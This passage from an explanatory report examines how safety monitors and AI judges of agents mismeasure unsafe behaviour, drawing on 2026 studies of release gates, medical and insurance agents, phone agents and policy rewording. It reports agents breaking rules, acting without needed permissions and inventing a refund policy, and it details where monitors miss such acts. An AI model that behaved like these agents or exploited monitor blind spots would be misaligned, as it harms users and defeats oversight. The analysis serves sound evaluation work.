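
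Reviewing only the flagged attempts takes much less work. Reviewers who read all 239 would find the 40 unsafe ones, and dividing 40 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimated total of 50 unsafe attempts. This estimate doesn't depend on specificity. The review removes 199 false alarms and leaves only 10 misses, although rechecking only one kind of verdict can make an ordinary score worse. The developer still has to know the sensitivity, and a random sample of 1,000 attempts would contain only about five unsafe acts to measure it on.

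The same arithmetic was central to a well-known medical dispute. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for who took part, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases. The test had given two false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected, a specificity of 99.5%. But that result is also compatible with a specificity of 98.5%, which would produce about 50 positives even if nobody in the sample had been infected. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) accounts for this uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate among the people tested.

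AI judges of agent safety can have much lower specificity than that. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of earlier conversations, tested a judge on 855 labelled cases. The judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality breaches but raised 95 false alarms, so its reported rate was 18% when the true rate was 7%. It missed more unauthorised actions, 9 of 64, but raised only 26 false alarms, so its reported rate of 9.5% was closer to the true 7.5%. A developer who chose judges by sensitivity alone would prefer the confidentiality verdicts, even though they give the worse estimate.

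Many test sets hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attack above a random safe session about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If half were attacks, about four in five alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

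With the attack rate still at 2%, changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved the proportion of correct alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%. This is the spectrum effect again, so a specificity measured on easy safe sessions won't hold for harder ones.

Sometimes a developer only has to show that the unsafe rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports, using the same equation that relates a true success rate to an observed one. For the hotel monitor, a limit of 1% becomes 2.78%. The observed 2.39% is lower, and with 10,000 attempts the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the specificity is estimated from 1,000 labelled safe attempts, the converted limit has a standard error of about 0.44 points, which is larger than the 0.39-point margin. The evidence is too weak in that case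 to show that the agent meets the limit.

### A gate that reported no failures

A monitor can also raise no alarms at all. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations in English and Chinese, mostly with five to nine customer messages. An AI judge scored each conversation for how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. A separate automated gate could block a release. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls to find out what these checks missed.

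In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated checks had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Some defects in this project were matters of tone, but others affected money or safety. In one type of test, for example, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then confirms the order. The agent has to check the cart for dairy, and a judge that scores only the tone of the latest reply won't detect a mistake.

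Despite the 0% result, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such defects. The gate ignored the judge's scores anyway and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The 0% therefore reflects how the developers connected the system more than how well a language model can recognise defects.

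No correction can recover the true defect rate from a reported rate of zero alone. When p = 0, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is Sp − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative for any useful checker, whatever the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can bound the true rate. A reported zero would also bound it if the gate's sensitivity were known. Finding no failures in 100 conversations is compatible with a long-run flag rate of up to 3.7%, so if the gate caught at least 80% of defective conversations, the defect rate would be below about 5%. If it caught only 20%, the limit would be about 18%. But measuring sensitivity also takes human labels, and this gate's sensitivity may be zero, in which case finding no failures sets no limit on the defect rate.

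Zhang and colleagues also calculate the true failure rate when a gate reports 10% failures. It would be 29% to 56%, given a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and an assumed specificity of 95% to 100%. They warn that this is only an illustration because the calculation mixes different units. The 22% is a share of recurring problems, the 0 of 23 is a share of distinct defects, and the formula needs a share of defective conversations or turns. These shares can be very different. If a problem occurs in 50 conversations and the gate flags one of them, it has caught the problem but only 2% of the defective conversations.

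The two batches also appear to overlap. Their numbering suggests that the conversations with the nine problems are among the 100 in which the gate flagged nothing, so the two catches probably came from the judge's log of low scores. If so, the 22% and the 0% measure different parts of the system and count different units.

Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. The human counts are therefore probably a minimum, but they are still much better evidence of the true rate than the gate's count of zero. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so these counts don't estimate the defect rate among ordinary customers.

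Even a perfect checker can't measure how often a rare failure happens from too few attempts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers models trained to write more secure code. Two thousand attempts per model typically produce no failures, so the failure rate is probably below 0.15% but not necessarily zero. If testing finds no failures either before or after the training, the developer can't tell whether the training helped.

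### Right outcome, unsafe route

Safety tests that check only the final outcome miss unsafe actions taken along the way. *GroundEval* and CORE are based on this concern, and recent audits in medicine give an idea of how often the problem occurs.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 medical cases in stages. The cases came from the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital (96), the American hospital database MIMIC-IV (96) and ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases (108). At each stage, an AI system had only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. No recommendation affected a real patient.

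An AI judge rated every decision for its potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and a rating of 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a random sample of 300 complete trajectories, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The sample contained extra trajectories that the judge considered unsafe, and Chen and colleagues reweighted the results to account for this. Of the trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, these shares had passed through at least one potentially unsafe decision:

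| Source | Share with an unsafe decision | 95% interval | Decisions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 43–67% | 4.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 60–88% | 5.8 |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 26–55% | 2.7 |

Some of the difference between sources probably comes from the number of decisions per case, since a longer case gives a system more chances to make an unsafe one. The set of systems tested also differed between sources, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran only on the Chinese hospital's cases. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of them, but 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision.

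The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which accounted for 42% of the failures in the Chinese hospital's cases. A checker that looks only for forbidden actions would miss these failures.

Without the clinicians, the audit would have reported 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, the judge's figure, instead of the 23.5% found by the clinical standard. Agreement between the two was low, with a kappa of 0.21. The clinical standard is also uncertain. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate had a kappa of 0.16. The 55.2% therefore depends on what this group of clinicians counted as unsafe, and the published interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of group.

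Checking only whether an agent has corrected one error can miss new ones. Chen and colleagues gave the systems feedback after their first error and let them continue. A detailed correction fixed 73.6% of the errors, compared with 24.8% for a bare rejection that only told the system to reconsider. But a new, unrelated safety problem followed within two stages in 30.2% of cases after a detailed correction and 19.7% after a bare rejection.

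Agents that deal with insurers and clinics show a similar gap. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated worlds built from real cases in which someone helped a patient get care. To order a walker, for instance, an agent has to find out which insurer pays and get the patient's consent before sharing any records. A program checks each action against the permissions and evidence the agent has at that moment. Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts and reached every required outcome in 921, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164, the agent lacked a necessary permission.

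The extra checks also changed comparisons between models:

| Model | All outcomes reached | Outcomes reached and no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% |

Claude's lead of almost 16 points over Grok and Kimi's lead of almost 18 points over Luna both disappear. These figures also depend on a reference. A language model translates each of the agent's requests into an operation that the program can check, and a wrong translation could create a false violation. But the program leaves out 134 rules of conduct that need human judgement, so the 28% may instead be too low.

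*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested the reliability of such findings on airline tasks. An AI judge flagged 36 attempts by Kimi-K2-Thinking that had earned full marks, and a manual review confirmed violations in 34 of them. In one, the agent told the customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that wasn't in the policy. Some were milder, such as unnecessarily passing a customer to a human. Because the review covered only flagged attempts, it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

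### Harmless because it couldn't act

An agent can avoid harm simply because it can't use the software. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-use agents on 700 risky moments from more than 130 apps. In one, the user has asked for a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps an empty part of the screen causes no harm, but it also gives no evidence that it recognised the risk.

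The main analysis used the 684 moments that a program could score:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

A test that counted only unsafe actions would rank AutoGLM as slightly safer than Gemini, although AutoGLM chose the safe action less than a third as often. Making agents less capable can improve this score. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from a subset of 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the share in the "neither" category rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

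The "neither" category also contains errors from incomplete references, because each moment lists only one safe and one unsafe action. When the listed safe action is to tap a particular button, for example, an agent may sensibly ask the user instead. Tang and colleagues found 98 such requests among the 2,390 responses in this category. Counting them all as safe raised an agent's safe-action rate by at most 4.8 points and did not change the agents' ranking.

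This is good evidence that the bias from incomplete references is sometimes small. But it covers only one kind of alternative, and nobody has checked how many of the other 2,292 responses were also reasonable. The correction also shrank Gemini's lead over Seed 2.0 Pro, the closest comparison, from 2.8 points to 0.9, or about six cases, so a few more overlooked alternatives could have reversed the order.

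### Rewording the policy

When an AI judge decides what is unsafe, the written policy is part of the reference. The verdict should depend on what the policy requires, not on its wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this by giving judges the same trajectories with different versions of a policy. Some versions changed only the sentence structure, the vocabulary or the position of the exceptions, and three annotators had to agree that each of these meant the same as the original. The study also repeated identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the results.

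For four small, inexpensive judges, rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond what chance would explain. The effect was statistically significant for three of them. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on every judge except Gemini 3 Flash, reaching 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini was most sensitive to changes in sentence structure, at 10.4%. Adding irrelevant details such as a version number changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, though this range includes changes due to chance.

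Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to the policy's content. Weng and colleagues say that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but their own figures show a much stronger reaction to real ones. Both effects are also larger in the sample than they would be in typical cases, because Weng and colleagues deliberately made ambiguous cases half of the sample from this dataset, when they are only about a tenth of the dataset.

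A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded with the same meaning than when the prompt stayed the same. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. But these changes are probably random variation, which repeated judging could reduce. The other judges' sensitivity to rewording depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four under one policy and the most sensitive of all the judges under another.

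Even if rewording the policy changes only a few verdicts, it can greatly distort an estimate of how often a rare event occurs. In the hotel example, a rewording that turned 1% of the safe verdicts on safe attempts into alarms would add about 98 false alarms, twice the number of real unsafe acts. A developer who compares two versions of an agent should therefore use the same policy text for both and publish it with the results.

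### Which error is worse

A checker's mistakes have different consequences depending on the decision that the test informs:

| Purpose of the test | Mistake | Reported result | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Rejects a real success | Capability looks too low | Release with too few safeguards |
| Dangerous capability | Passes a failure | Capability looks too high | Unnecessary safeguards or delay |
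| Safety | Misses an unsafe act | Agent looks too safe | Unexpected harm |
| Safety | Flags a safe act | Agent looks too dangerous | Wasted reviews or delay |

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once an agent can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. The agent completes 60%, but the checker rejects a quarter of its successes because they use unexpected methods. The measured rate is 45%, so the company releases the agent without the extra safeguards. In an ordinary product comparison, the same error would only lower the agent a few places on a leaderboard.

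Coding benchmarks can affect safety decisions. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it described the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key part of the "medium" level in one of its risk categories. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. SWE-Bench Pro rejects good solutions and accepts incomplete ones, so it could make a model look less or more capable than it is.

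False alarms and misses also affect a safety claim differently. As with success rates, the true unsafe rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the monitor's minimum sensitivity. For the hotel monitor, a flag rate of 2.39% and a sensitivity of at least 60% limit the unsafe rate to 4.0%, apart from sampling error. The developer doesn't need to know the specificity, because false alarms make this limit higher than necessary but don't make the claim false. If the sensitivity is really 10%, though, the claim may be false. Anyone defending a safety case should therefore put most of their effort into finding out what the monitor misses.

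For day-to-day monitoring, the better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Compare the hotel monitor with a stricter one that has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9%:

| Per 10,000 attempts | Hotel monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts caught | 40 | 25 |
| Unsafe acts missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 199 | 10 |

The stricter monitor raises 189 fewer false alarms than the original but misses 15 more unsafe acts. The original is therefore the better choice if missing one unsafe act is worse than reviewing about 13 false alarms, which is likely for a leaked address and less likely for a rude reply.

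The stricter monitor is better for estimating the unsafe rate, even though it misses half of the unsafe acts. With 1,000 labelled safe attempts, uncertainty about its specificity adds a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points to the corrected rate, compared with 0.6 for the original monitor. A developer may reasonably use one monitor to catch unsafe acts and another to measure how common they are.
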